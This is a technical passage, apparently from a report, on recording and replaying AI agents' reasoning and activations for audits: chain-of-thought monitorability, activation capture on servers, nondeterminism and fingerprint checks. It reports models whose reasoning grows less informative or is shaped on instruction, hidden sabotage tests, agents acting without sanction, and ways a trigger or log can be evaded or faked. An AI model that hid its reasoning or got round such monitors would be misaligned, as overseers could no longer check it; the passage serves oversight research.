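Keyword matching is crude, but an operator who kept only the answers would have lost the evidence in more than half of these cases. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives examples of the same pattern in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model that runs its layers several times per token. With more loops, some of its answers became shorter and no longer mentioned the planted cue, although the reasoning still did. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is.

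Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model read Astra's reasoning and tried to work out what Astra had done or what had influenced it. For most lengths of reasoning, this was harder than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and more often wrote almost none or none at all. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion.

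Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

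Some tasks need no written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough, but many harmful actions take a person less than 15 minutes. On tasks that do require written reasoning, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide that reasoning inside unrelated text.

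I would not conclude from this that operators should stop saving it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. This was still true on average in the non-adversarial tests of Astra.

Saving a model's reasoning also makes it possible to ask the model follow-up questions. OpenAI put the original prompt, reasoning and answer back into the model's context and asked it questions such as whether it had used the hint. The model's new reasoning often helped the monitor, more than its new answers alone did.

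After OpenAI's agents took part in unsanctioned activity in the Hugging Face hacking incident, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

A record of a model's reasoning doesn't replace a record of its actions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, monitors with access to the actions did much better than those with access only to the reasoning. A highly sensitive monitor with access to both missed almost nothing.

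Outside operators may be unable to save the original reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. They recommend giving qualified third parties access. An operator who receives only a summary should label it as one in the log, because a summary can omit things the model wrote.

### Recording everything briefly, sampling and triggers

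Few operators can afford to keep activations from every session for long. They can instead keep all of them briefly, a random sample, or only those from sessions that set off a trigger.

Keeping one layer from every session for a week would take about 570 TB for the 8-billion-parameter model at a million sessions a day. This works well for incidents that someone notices quickly, but it would not have helped the imaginary bank, where the complaint came months later.

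A 1% random sample of the same data adds only 0.8 TB a day, so the operator can keep it for much longer. The drawback is that any particular incident has a 99% chance of being missing. The odds improve if the same failure happens repeatedly. With a sampling rate p and k affected sessions:

```
P(at least one recorded) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Recording a random 1% of sessions gives a 63% chance of capturing at least one affected session if there are 100, and a 95% chance if there are 300. A random sample also contains ordinary sessions, which an auditor needs to estimate how often a probe raises false alarms.

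Triggers select sessions to save where trouble seems likely. The server might save a session when the agent deletes a file or a probe score is high. If one session in a thousand sets off a trigger, saving all 32 layers of those sessions takes 2.6 TB a day. The server has to hold recent activations temporarily, because otherwise the vectors that led to the action would be gone by the time a trigger fires.

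Someone has to anticipate a failure to write a trigger for it. Suppose the company in the Kestrel example saves activations whenever its agent deletes a file, pays more than $10,000 or writes "bypass" or "unauthorised" in its reasoning. A user tells the agent that Kestrel's invoices are already approved, and it pays 40 fake ones of $900 each. No trigger fires, because the agent deletes nothing, each payment is under the limit, and the agent writes "approved supplier, proceed" in its reasoning. When the accountants notice six weeks later that $36,000 is missing, the company has saved activations from thousands of routine deletions but none from the Kestrel chat.

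The hint experiments contain real cases of this. A trigger that searched GPT-OSS-120B's answers for hint-related keywords would have fired in none of the 819 cases where a hint had influenced the model, even though 93% of its reasoning traces contained those keywords. One of Young's hints moved the wrong answer to position A, so a text rule would have nothing to match.

Changing the model can also break a trigger. In one coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe a forbidden workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary code modularisation. A rule that searched for "bypass" would therefore have worked better on Sol, the older model.

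The safest basis is a record that doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what will matter. For the 8-billion-parameter model, an operator might keep:

- token ids, settings and fingerprints for every session (about 0.1 TB a day)
- five middle layers at the last token before each action, for every session (0.8 TB)
- all layers for a random 0.1% of sessions (2.6 TB)
- all layers for sessions that set off a trigger, if these are another 0.1% (2.6 TB)

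This adds up to about 6 TB a day, compared with 2,600 TB for recording everything. In the Kestrel case, the company would have the exact tokens and the vectors from just before each payment. The percentages are only a starting point, and the law may require the company to keep some records longer or delete others sooner.

### A sample log record

A saved vector is of little use without a record of which token it came from. Serving software mixes tokens from different users in one batch and splits long prompts into chunks, so Goodfire had to label its activations with a sequence id, token offset and chunk index. Records also have to be hard to alter unnoticed, so Ojewale and colleagues recommend append-only, tamper-evident storage. A common method is to include a hash of the previous record in each new one.

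Operators should test the recording format before they need it. *Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) proposes a suitable test, though for a different kind of system. The tester restores the saved state in a fresh process, gives it the same next input and randomness as the original run, and compares the two outputs. If they differ, the record is probably missing something that affected the model.

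The record below covers one call to the model, in which the agent pays a Kestrel invoice. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session and call | Session 4821, call 17 | Puts the calls in order |
| Time | 2026-12-01, 14:03:22 UTC | Matches the call to payments and other logs |
| Weights | Hash of the model file and any add-on weights | Identifies the exact model |
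| Software and hardware | Server version, GPU type, 16-bit numbers | Helps a replay match the original |
| Tokenizer and template | Hash of each | Shows how messages became tokens |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 103 | Shows how the server picked each token |
| Prompt token ids | 9,412 ids, including the hidden system message | Shows exactly what the model received |
| Other inputs | Hash and location of each image; none here | Covers inputs that token ids don't capture |
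| Output token ids | 188 ids, at positions 9,413 to 9,600 | Shows exactly what the model produced |
| Written reasoning | Positions 9,413 to 9,560; original, not a summary | Separates the reasoning from the command |
| Log-probabilities | One for each output token | Gives a first check on a replay |
| Expert routing | None for this model | Records which parts of a mixture-of-experts model processed each token |
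| Action | Exact payment command sent, and the bank's reply | Shows what happened outside the model |
| Configuration | Rollout flags, safety-filter version, approval number | Shows who authorised this setup |
| Probe scores | "Deception" probe, version 3: highest score 0.12, at position 9,544 | Allows a quick search across sessions |
| Fingerprint | 8 bytes per token | Checks a later replay against this run |
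| Activations | Layers 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, position 9,560, after the MLP; file location and hash | Preserves the state just before the command |
| Reason for saving activations | Standard policy; no trigger, not in the random sample | Lets an auditor correct for how the operator selected the data |
| Deletion date | Separate dates for tokens and activations | Applies the retention policy |
| Previous record | Hash of the record for call 16 | Reveals later changes to the log |

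## Capturing internal state while a model is serving users

To save the activations listed in the sample record, an operator has to copy them while the model is writing the payment command, because the GPU soon reuses the memory that holds them. A few lines of code can do this on a laboratory machine, but on a live server the same code can slow the service severely or save the wrong vectors without any error message.

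### Copying activations with a hook

PyTorch, the software library behind most open models, builds a model out of modules, such as a layer or the MLP inside it. A hook is a function that PyTorch runs whenever a particular module finishes. This one saves the output of layer 14:

```
saved = []

def copy_output(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.detach().clone())

model.layers[14].register_forward_hook(copy_output)
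model(prompt_tokens)
```

The call to `clone` makes a separate copy that later steps can't overwrite. Hooks like this reach only a module's inputs and outputs. Yu, Xiong and colleagues avoid this limit in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) with DMI-Lib, which lets the operator insert a small copying module anywhere in the model's code.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes a Python package, NNsight, that lets researchers work with a model's internals without writing hooks by hand. They refer to a module by name, read or change its output with ordinary PyTorch operations, and mark the values they want to keep. NNsight can also combine several prompts in one pass and copy a vector from one to another, as in the task-vector experiments. Researchers without large GPUs can send the same code to NDIF, a shared service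 that runs it on open models and returns only the marked values. An outside auditor could study a closed model in much the same way, without holding its weights, if the developer offered such a service.

### Matching rows to requests

To keep the GPU busy, a server stacks tokens from many requests into one block, with one row per token, and runs the block through the model in a single forward pass. Requests join and leave between passes, and the server splits long prompts into chunks. A hook therefore receives a block of vectors with no indication of which user each row belongs to.

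*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), an open-source library for running probes on live models, recovers this from the server's scheduling data. Suppose one pass contains three requests. A is partway through its reply, B has a long prompt that the server is processing in chunks, and C has just arrived.

| Request | Prompt length | Tokens already processed | Tokens in this pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 1 |
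| B | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The software goes through the requests in order, gives each one the next free rows, and numbers those rows onwards from the tokens already processed. Rows and positions both start at 0:

```
row      = first free row + i
position = tokens already processed + i      for i = 0, 1, 2, …
If position ≥ prompt length, the token is part of the reply.
```

| Rows | Request | Positions | Tokens |
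|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 7 | Third token of the reply |
| 1–4 | B | 4–7 | Middle of the prompt |
| 5–7 | C | 0–2 | The whole prompt |

In the next pass, A and C each contribute one reply token, and B contributes the last two tokens of its prompt. Row 3, which belonged to B in the previous pass, now belongs to C. Software that reused the old mapping would file C's vector under B's session, creating both a privacy breach and false evidence.

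vLLM already keeps most of this information. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin from a UK government code repository, reads a list of request ids and a list of the rows where each request starts and ends, which here would be 0, 1, 5, 8.

If the server reuses cached keys and values for the start of a prompt, the model doesn't recompute the residual stream for those tokens, so they have no row to copy. An agent's later calls usually repeat the earlier conversation, so the message about Kestrel's invoices might pass through the layers only on the first call. The documented version of vLLM's own feature for saving hidden states saves vectors for prompt tokens only, according to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which was written by the developers of DMI-Lib. The feature would therefore miss position 9,560 in the sample record, which is in the reply.

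### Captures that look right but aren't

The hook above works only if a layer returns the residual stream. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, a layer returns two vectors instead, the MLP's output and the residual stream before the MLP, and the next layer adds them. For example, with two-number vectors, if the MLP's output is (0.5, −2) and the earlier residual stream is (3, 1), the hook should save their sum, (3.5, −1). A hook that takes the first item saves (0.5, −2), which has the right length and number format, so a probe will run on it and return a meaningless score.

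Fast servers also record their GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it at each step. The replay bypasses Python, so an ordinary hook never runs. Undercurrent has to turn CUDA graphs off, which slows the server. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds the copying step into the graph by default. An operator can catch missing captures by comparing the number of saved vectors with the number of tokens the model processed.

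Large models cause another problem because each GPU computes only part of a layer's result, and the GPUs then add their parts together. A hook that runs before this addition saves an incomplete vector, and one that runs afterwards on every GPU saves several identical copies. Goodfire copied the residual stream after the addition, and vLLM-Lens copies from only one of the GPUs that share a layer. Yu and colleagues save whatever each GPU holds and label it so that an analyst can join the pieces later.

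Attention shares are harder to capture because fast servers never write them to the GPU's main memory. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) modifies the attention code to keep only the shares above a threshold. A token's shares add up to one, so at most ten can reach 0.1, and the output stays small even for long prompts. Capturing the shares this way increased the average time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing them.

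Copying internal state can change what the model computes, because it may force the GPU to round an intermediate value to 16 bits when it would otherwise have kept more precision. When Yu and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen3 model, copying the residual stream left the output identical to the last bit, but copying queries or keys changed it slightly in 16-bit mode. This is a good reason to prefer the residual stream for routine records.

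### Comparing two backends

The best check is to run the same tokens through two independent backends and compare the captures:

```
relative error = ‖capture − reference‖ / ‖reference‖
```

Before each release of Undercurrent, Khatri runs a test on two tiny models with random weights, one Llama and one GPT-2. The test loads each model into both vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, a standard research library. The two libraries' captures from the first and last layers must match at every token to within a relative error of 0.001. Mistaking the MLP's output for the residual stream gives an error of around one (0.87 in the two-number example), so the test should catch it easily.

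This test is necessary but rather narrow. An operator should repeat it on the real model with the production settings, and allow a larger error if the model uses 16-bit numbers. It also makes sense to run one request alone and then alongside others of different lengths, since testing a single request can't detect rows that went to the wrong user.

The reference needs care too. Dumas (2025) warns in *nnterp* that tools which reimplement a model, such as TransformerLens, introduce numerical differences from the original. Modules with the same name can also do different things in different implementations. In an example from UW SyFI Lab's *Ekka* (2026), a module calculates the sines and cosines of rotation angles in Hugging Face but applies the rotation in vLLM.

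When two backends disagree, either could be wrong. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, checked over 50 models in Neuronpedia's interp-engine against other tools and found several incorrect outputs in those tools. *Ekka* describes a fault in vLLM that cut Gemma 3's accuracy on a standard benchmark by nearly 30% without producing a warning. If an incident happened on a server with such a fault, the faulty activations are the accurate record, because activations from a healthy backend would show what the model should have computed instead of what it did compute.

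### Stopping a request or only watching it

With inline reading, the model waits for a probe's score before continuing, so a high score can stop the request. With asynchronous reading, the server queues each vector and continues while the probe processes them. This doesn't delay the reply, but if the probe is too slow, the queue fills and the server must either discard vectors or wait.

Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per vector, about twice as long as the model took per token. The queue held four vectors, and each run produced 1,008.

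| When the queue is full | Vectors processed | Vectors dropped | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe, for comparison | – | – | 21.3 |
| Drop the oldest | 479 | 529 | 20.6 |
| Drop the newest | 503 | 505 | 19.7 |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 0 | 9.9 |

Khatri, who developed Undercurrent, ran these tests on a laptop processor with GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. The tests show how the queue behaves under heavy load, but not how often a real probe would lose data. A more realistic probe took about 0.16 milliseconds per vector, and its queue never held more than one vector.

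Still, losing a few vectors could matter if one of them came from just before a payment. The log should list the dropped positions so an investigator can distinguish lost data from data the operator never meant to keep. Undercurrent counts what it drops, but its built-in logs contain only the shape and number format of each tensor, so an operator who wants to keep the vectors has to add separate storage.

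Inline reading slows generation. Eight of the realistic probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time GPT-2 took on the laptop. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B takes about 7 milliseconds per token on an H100 GPU, so the same delay would add 18%. Under vLLM, Undercurrent can't stop a request until the model has generated at least one more token, and waiting for one user's probe delays everyone else in the batch. The extra token is probably harmless for an agent, provided the software waits for the complete command before sending a payment.

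The operator also has to decide what happens if an inline probe crashes or takes too long. Undercurrent can let the request continue or stop it. Stopping is safer for payments, although a broken probe would then block legitimate ones.

### Results on GPUs and large models

Khatri makes no claims about speed on GPUs. Other developers have measured it for their own tools:

| Source | Model and hardware | What the tool read | Slowdown |
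|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 4 to 14 billion parameters, one H100 | Seven tensors per layer, copied to main memory | 0.4–6.8% |
| Blum and colleagues | 8 to 123 billion parameters, two to eight A100s | One probe or steering method at a time | 1.84% on average |
| *vLLM-Lens* | OPT-30B, one GPU | One layer, every token | About 20% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because Yu and colleagues measured theirs against Hugging Face, which is slower than vLLM. In a separate test on vLLM, saving every layer's hidden states slowed moderate online traffic by about 6%. Ordinary PyTorch hooks slowed the Hugging Face runs by 34–60%.

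Blum and colleagues keep the overhead low by doing the calculations on the GPU, inside the CUDA graph, and sending out only a few bytes per request, such as a probe score. This is enough for monitoring, but a full record requires moving the vectors, and the connection between the GPU and main memory has limited capacity. When Yu and colleagues exceeded that capacity, processing took 692% longer than without capture. Dropping the captures from some requests reduced the slowdown to 56%. The trade-off Khatri found on a laptop therefore exists on a large GPU too, though only at much higher data rates.

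Research tools are less suited to live traffic. On Llama 3.1 8B, Blum and colleagues found that NNsight and TransformerLens increased the time between tokens by 154–494%. NNsight is improving. In a provisional test, a development version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four.

An operator can reduce the overhead further by capturing internal state from only some requests. OrigaMI gives each request a set of on/off switches, one per tool, which would suit the small random samples described earlier. Yu and colleagues' software can prioritize chosen requests when it has to drop data, so the company in the Kestrel example could protect captures from sessions involving payments.

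Capture also works on the largest open models. vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter model Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes, using 16 H100s.

### Harvesting billions of activations

Researchers sometimes need far more activations than any audit would. Goodfire saved 3 billion activation vectors from Kimi K2 Thinking to train a feature dictionary, a tool that splits activations into components people can interpret. At 100 tokens per second, this would have taken almost a year. Goodfire modified the serving software SGLang and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, the job would take about six hours on ten such machines.

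Much of the speed came from running the model on existing text. This required only prefill, which is much faster per token than decoding, and let Goodfire leave out CUDA graphs, which mainly help with decoding. A monitor that has to stop a payment can't wait for the finished text, because it needs the activations while the model is still writing.

The copying itself happened in stages so that the model never had to wait for a disk:

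1. The GPU copied each block of vectors into a reserved area of its own memory.
2. A small record of where the block was and which tokens it contained went into a queue.
3. A separate thread waited until the copy was complete, then moved the block to main memory.
4. Another thread separated the block into individual texts, compressed them and wrote them to disk.

In the last stage, Goodfire also had to work out which token each vector came from. This required care even without live users, because some of SGLang's internal fields, including the one for sequence lengths, mean different things in prefill and in decoding.

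## Recomputing internal state from a saved transcript

An operator who keeps the exact inputs and the weights can recompute activations later, with small rounding differences, instead of storing them. This can save gigabytes of storage per session.

Replay is also fast, because an investigator already has the whole reply and needs only prefill. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding. If the agent software deleted earlier reasoning between calls, the investigator has to replay each call separately.

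### Generating again and feeding back

"Rerunning the model" can mean two procedures. An investigator can give the model the original prompt and let it write a new answer (regeneration), or feed it the prompt together with the saved answer (replay). Only replay reliably recovers the internal state behind the original action.

Suppose the Kestrel agent's next token will be either "pay", with a score of 24.625, or "hold", with a score of 24.5, and the server always picks the token with the higher score (greedy decoding). On a second run, rounding moves each score by 0.125, the smallest step a common 16-bit format can represent at this size.

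| | Original run | Regeneration | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "pay" | 24.625 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Score for "hold" | 24.5 | 24.625 | 24.625 |
| Next token | "pay" | "hold" | "pay", from the transcript |
| What follows | A payment command | A message asking for approval | The same payment command |

If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "pay" would have fallen from 53% to 47%. The change is tiny, but the regenerated session never reaches the payment, so its later activations can't be used to explain why the agent paid. In the replay, the next position receives the same token as before, so the numerical difference stays small.

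The scores in this example are close to those in a real case. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompt through Qwen3-8B several times. At the 280th generated token, one score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two tokens and changed the rest of the output.

Such near-ties are rare at any one position. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran fixed texts through a small Qwen model, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, always where the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart. Earlier work they cite found changes at 0.3–1.3% of positions on larger models. If positions are independent, a regenerated 188-token reply like the one in the sample record would differ between 43% and 91% of the time at those rates.

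Once two runs of the same request differ, their outputs rarely match again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, once with the request running alone and once on a busy server. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched immediately after it.

### Why identical requests give different results

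Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, and just above 256 it can represent only even numbers:

```
(256 + 1) + 1 = 256      each 1 disappears in rounding
256 + (1 + 1) = 258
```

GPUs usually add in a more precise format and round at the end, so real errors are much smaller. But a model sums thousands of products to compute each number in a vector, and several things can change the order of addition.

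The most common reason recomputed state differs from the original is other traffic on the server. The software picks the fastest GPU routine (a "kernel") for the current batch, and with a small batch it may split a long sum into parts that run in parallel. The same request can therefore get slightly different results depending on what other requests the server is handling. In an experiment by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, 1,000 identical runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, even though the server always picked the top token.

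Qi and colleagues measured the effect of the batch by repeating each request ten times, changing only the other requests processed with it. With ordinary batching, two runs produced the same text 52.59% of the time. On a Gemma model split across two GPUs, agreement fell from 72.4% with two requests in the batch to 21.8% with eight. They also report that changing the batch altered the command in two of 188 function-calling queries. At that rate, about 1%, an agent that issues thousands of commands a day would regularly be affected.

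Hardware and software can change a model's output even when a request runs alone. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that each generation of Nvidia GPU rounds differently inside its matrix units, and that the software picks different kernels for each. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, ran models with 8-bit weights on a single GPU and changed only the kernel. None of the eight test prompts gave the same output with both kernels. Qi and colleagues got different outputs from repeated runs of one request on an H100, with nothing else in the batch, until they switched off one attention library.

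Mixture-of-experts models are harder to replay because they send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, or experts. When two experts score almost equally, a replay can route the token to a different one than the original run did, so different weights process it. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, so another user's tokens can affect the routing. Saving the choice of experts lets an investigator force the same routing during replay, if the software supports it.

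### Making runs identical

An operator who needs exact agreement can serve the model with batch-invariant kernels, which always add numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. These kernels slow every request, including those that nobody will ever audit. Gond and colleagues measured a server handling 11 requests, one of which needed reproducible output. With these kernels, its speed fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

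LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens quickly and checks them afterwards. It reruns recent tokens in blocks of a fixed shape, so that additions happen in the same order each time, and releases the tokens that match. At a mismatch, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests never need this correction.

BlockLock keeps the ordinary kernels and fixes the shape of the data they receive. In its main version, each request occupies one row of a table with a fixed number of rows and a fixed width, and padding fills the unused space. The other requests can then change without affecting the protected request. In tests by Qi and colleagues, all repeated runs produced the same tokens and the same 20 highest scores at each step.

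| Method | What it keeps identical | What the guarantee doesn't cover | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Results for every request, at any batch size | Other GPU types | 118–150% more time than standard vLLM |
| LLM-42 | Output tokens, for requests that ask for it | Other GPU types | Grows with the share of requests that ask for it |
| BlockLock, main version | Scores and tokens of protected requests | Other batch sizes, GPU types or numbers of GPUs; mixture-of-experts models untested | 5–7% more time than standard vLLM on average; 43.5% over ordinary PyTorch batching in the worst of six other tests |

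BlockLock looks like the best fit for auditing if the operator can keep its hardware and settings stable, because it adds little overhead and the investigator can fill the other rows of the batch with anything. However, it fixes the shapes for reading the prompt and for generating tokens separately, so a replay that reads the whole transcript in one pass uses different shapes from the original generation. To recover exactly the same activations, the investigator would have to regenerate the answer under the original settings and capture them along the way. Batch-invariant kernels avoid this problem because they add numbers in the same order in both phases.

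None of the three helps if the company has replaced its GPUs since the incident. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that give identical results on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs for a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. Attention and some smaller steps still run on the ordinary code, so the kernels don't yet guarantee that a whole replay will match. Both the original session and the replay would also have to use these kernels, so for most past sessions the realistic goal is a replay very close to the original.

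### How far the activations drift

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) reports differences that would make replay nearly useless. The paper compares generation with a KV cache against generation that recomputes everything at each step, using three open models in 16-bit precision. The outputs differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs. In the first layer of Mistral 7B, the vectors from the two methods were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.015.

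These numbers don't measure replay drift, because Chodavarapu and Xu compared the vectors just after generation began. By then, most pairs of runs had already chosen different first tokens, so they were mostly comparing the vectors of different words. The results also conflict with one another. The paper reports that the cached and uncached runs had identical states after reading the prompt, in which case they should have chosen the same first token. Its main results give an average divergence of more than 10 between the two sets of predictions, but a later test on the same models gives about 0.11, with roughly 1% of tokens changed. Qasim and colleagues found no differences between cached and uncached outputs in their short tests.

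One finding from *The Illusion of Equivalence* holds up well. In 32-bit precision, caching changed no tokens in 600 examples per model, which points to rounding as the cause when caching does change tokens.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiment is closer to a replay because the tokens were the same in both runs. They measured how much the gap between the two highest scores moved when the text ran in a batch of 32 instead of alone:

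| Number format | Typical change in the gap | Top token changed, out of 32,640 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00001 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.011 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.084 | 320 |

In both 16-bit formats, about half of the gaps didn't change at all. The size of the changes varied by only around 5% with position in the text, so there was no sign of errors building up. This is encouraging for long sessions, though the model had only half a billion parameters and the texts were short.

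Testing replay at a single text length can be misleading. On the same small model, batching changed more than half of the gaps in 384-token texts at batch sizes 8 and 16, but none at batch size 32. In 512-token texts, it changed none at any of these batch sizes. An operator who tested replay only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that it was exact.

These measurements are of the model's output scores, but an auditor usually wants vectors from the middle layers. The operator should measure drift in those vectors directly, using sessions whose activations it has already saved. It can replay these sessions, calculate the relative error at each layer, and run its probes on both the saved and replayed vectors. If the alarm threshold is 0.5 and a probe gives 0.52 on the saved vectors but 0.48 on the replayed ones, the investigator should treat scores in that range as undecided.

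Hybrid models, which compress part of the conversation into a running summary, need separate tests. *FrontierReplay* (2026) describes a method that keeps the inputs to the summarising layers and recomputes only the summary. The recomputed summary was bit-for-bit identical to the one from an uninterrupted pass over the same tokens. However, both passes read existing text, so this doesn't show that a replay would match a summary built up during generation.

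### Checking a replay with DiFR

An investigator needs to distinguish harmless rounding differences from those caused by a wrong model or an altered log. DiFR (divergence from reference) offers two checks, one on tokens and one on activations.

The token check uses the way many servers choose tokens at random. The server draws a random number g for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature T (which controls how random the output is), adds it to the token's score and picks the highest total. The seed determines all the random numbers, so someone who knows it can repeat the draw:

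```
total(token) = score(token) + T · g(token)
DiFR score   = highest total in the replay − total of the saved token
               (capped at a fixed maximum)
```

Suppose the saved token is "pay", T is 0.7, and the replay gives "pay" a score of 24.5 and "hold" a score of 24.625. If the seed gives random numbers of 0.2 for "pay" and 0.1 for "hold", multiplying each by T and adding it to the score gives totals of 24.64 and 24.695. The replay would have picked "hold", but the DiFR score is only 0.055, which rounding could easily explain. If the replay had given "pay" a score of 21.5, the DiFR score would be about 3.06. One such token is weak evidence, but a session with many of them probably came from a different model or different settings.

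On Llama 3.1 8B, about 99% of tokens from correctly configured servers matched the replay exactly. A version compressed to 4-bit weights still matched on 92%, so the token check has to average over many tokens.

The activation check needs far fewer. The server multiplies each activation vector a by a random matrix P, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful and roughly preserves the distances between vectors. The result is the fingerprint. During replay, the investigator does the same with the recomputed vector â and measures the distance:

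```
fingerprint = P a
distance    = ‖P a − P â‖
```

Karvonen and colleagues count one byte for each number in a fingerprint, so the 8 bytes per token in the sample record would hold eight numbers.

The table shows how both checks performed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the paper's three models. It gives the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a check separates faulty runs from correct ones, with false alarms limited to 1%. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

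| Fault | Token check, 300 tokens | Token check, 10,000 tokens | Activation check, 2 tokens | Activation check, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The activation check can't detect a wrong seed or temperature because these affect only the choice of token, which happens after the model has computed its activations. The token check missed the temperature change because the correct runs came from several kinds of GPU setup, whose normal variation hid it. When the replay used the same hardware and software as the original, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

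Replay results for this model also depended on the software. Correct runs in Hugging Face matched the vLLM reference on only 95% of tokens, slightly fewer than runs with the 8-bit cache fault did. An investigator who replayed a vLLM session in Hugging Face could easily mistake the difference for a fault.

### What a matching fingerprint proves

A matching fingerprint is good evidence that the saved text and the saved state belong together, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the text.

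Suppose the company in the Kestrel example wants to hide what its agent did. An employee writes a fake reply in which the agent warns the user about the invoices. The employee then runs the reply through the model and saves the resulting fingerprints. An auditor who replays the log will find a perfect match at every token, because the model did process this text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call fingerprints a proof of "reconstructability" and not of "generation authenticity".

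The token check makes this fraud much harder. The model probably wouldn't have produced the employee's wording with the logged seed, so many tokens would get high DiFR scores. With greedy decoding, the check doesn't require a seed, since the saved token should always have the highest logit or one very close to it.

But both checks would also pass if the company changed the prompt, had the model reply to the new one, and logged the result as the original session. The best protection is to send a hash of each record to someone outside the company as soon as the call ends. The company then can't replace the record later without being detected, though it still has to log the call honestly in the first place.

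### Exact and reconstructed prompts

An exact prefix is the sequence of tokens the model had processed at the moment under investigation. A reconstructed prompt is a later attempt to rebuild that sequence from messages, templates and database entries, and it can differ from the exact prefix in ways that are easy to miss.

The standard template for Llama 3.2, for example, inserts the current date into the system message. Cooper and colleagues were comparing GPUs, and when their tests ran past midnight, the same question produced different prompts. Up to 37.60% of the outputs that should have matched did not, and the difference appeared to come from the GPUs.

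Templates caused similar confusion when Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the services with high DiFR scores, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older template and system message, which probably explains much of the difference. Their scores therefore aren't good evidence that either company was running a degraded model.

Reconstructing a prompt can introduce a signal that was absent from the original session. Suppose a company has exact tokens for 40 ordinary sessions from December but only chat text for 40 sessions with fake invoices. In January, an analyst rebuilds the missing prompts using a template that inserts the current date, so they contain a January date while the saved prompts contain December dates. The analyst then captures activations from all 80 sessions and trains a probe to tell the groups apart. The probe classifies every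 session correctly by detecting the date, but the analyst mistakenly reports the result as evidence that the model had internally recognised the fraud.

To avoid this, the analyst should prepare both groups the same way, even if that means rebuilding prompts for the ordinary sessions too. Each saved vector should also carry a label for the kind of prompt it came from, as in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026), a study of monitors for AI agents.

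Agents add another source of error because their prompts contain the results of earlier actions. If the Kestrel agent looked up the supplier in a database, the replay must use the answer it received at the time. Running the lookup again might return a record that someone has since corrected. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) recommends freezing the whole context the model received, including retrieved documents, memory and the list of available tools, none of which a seed controls.

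### What to save for a replay

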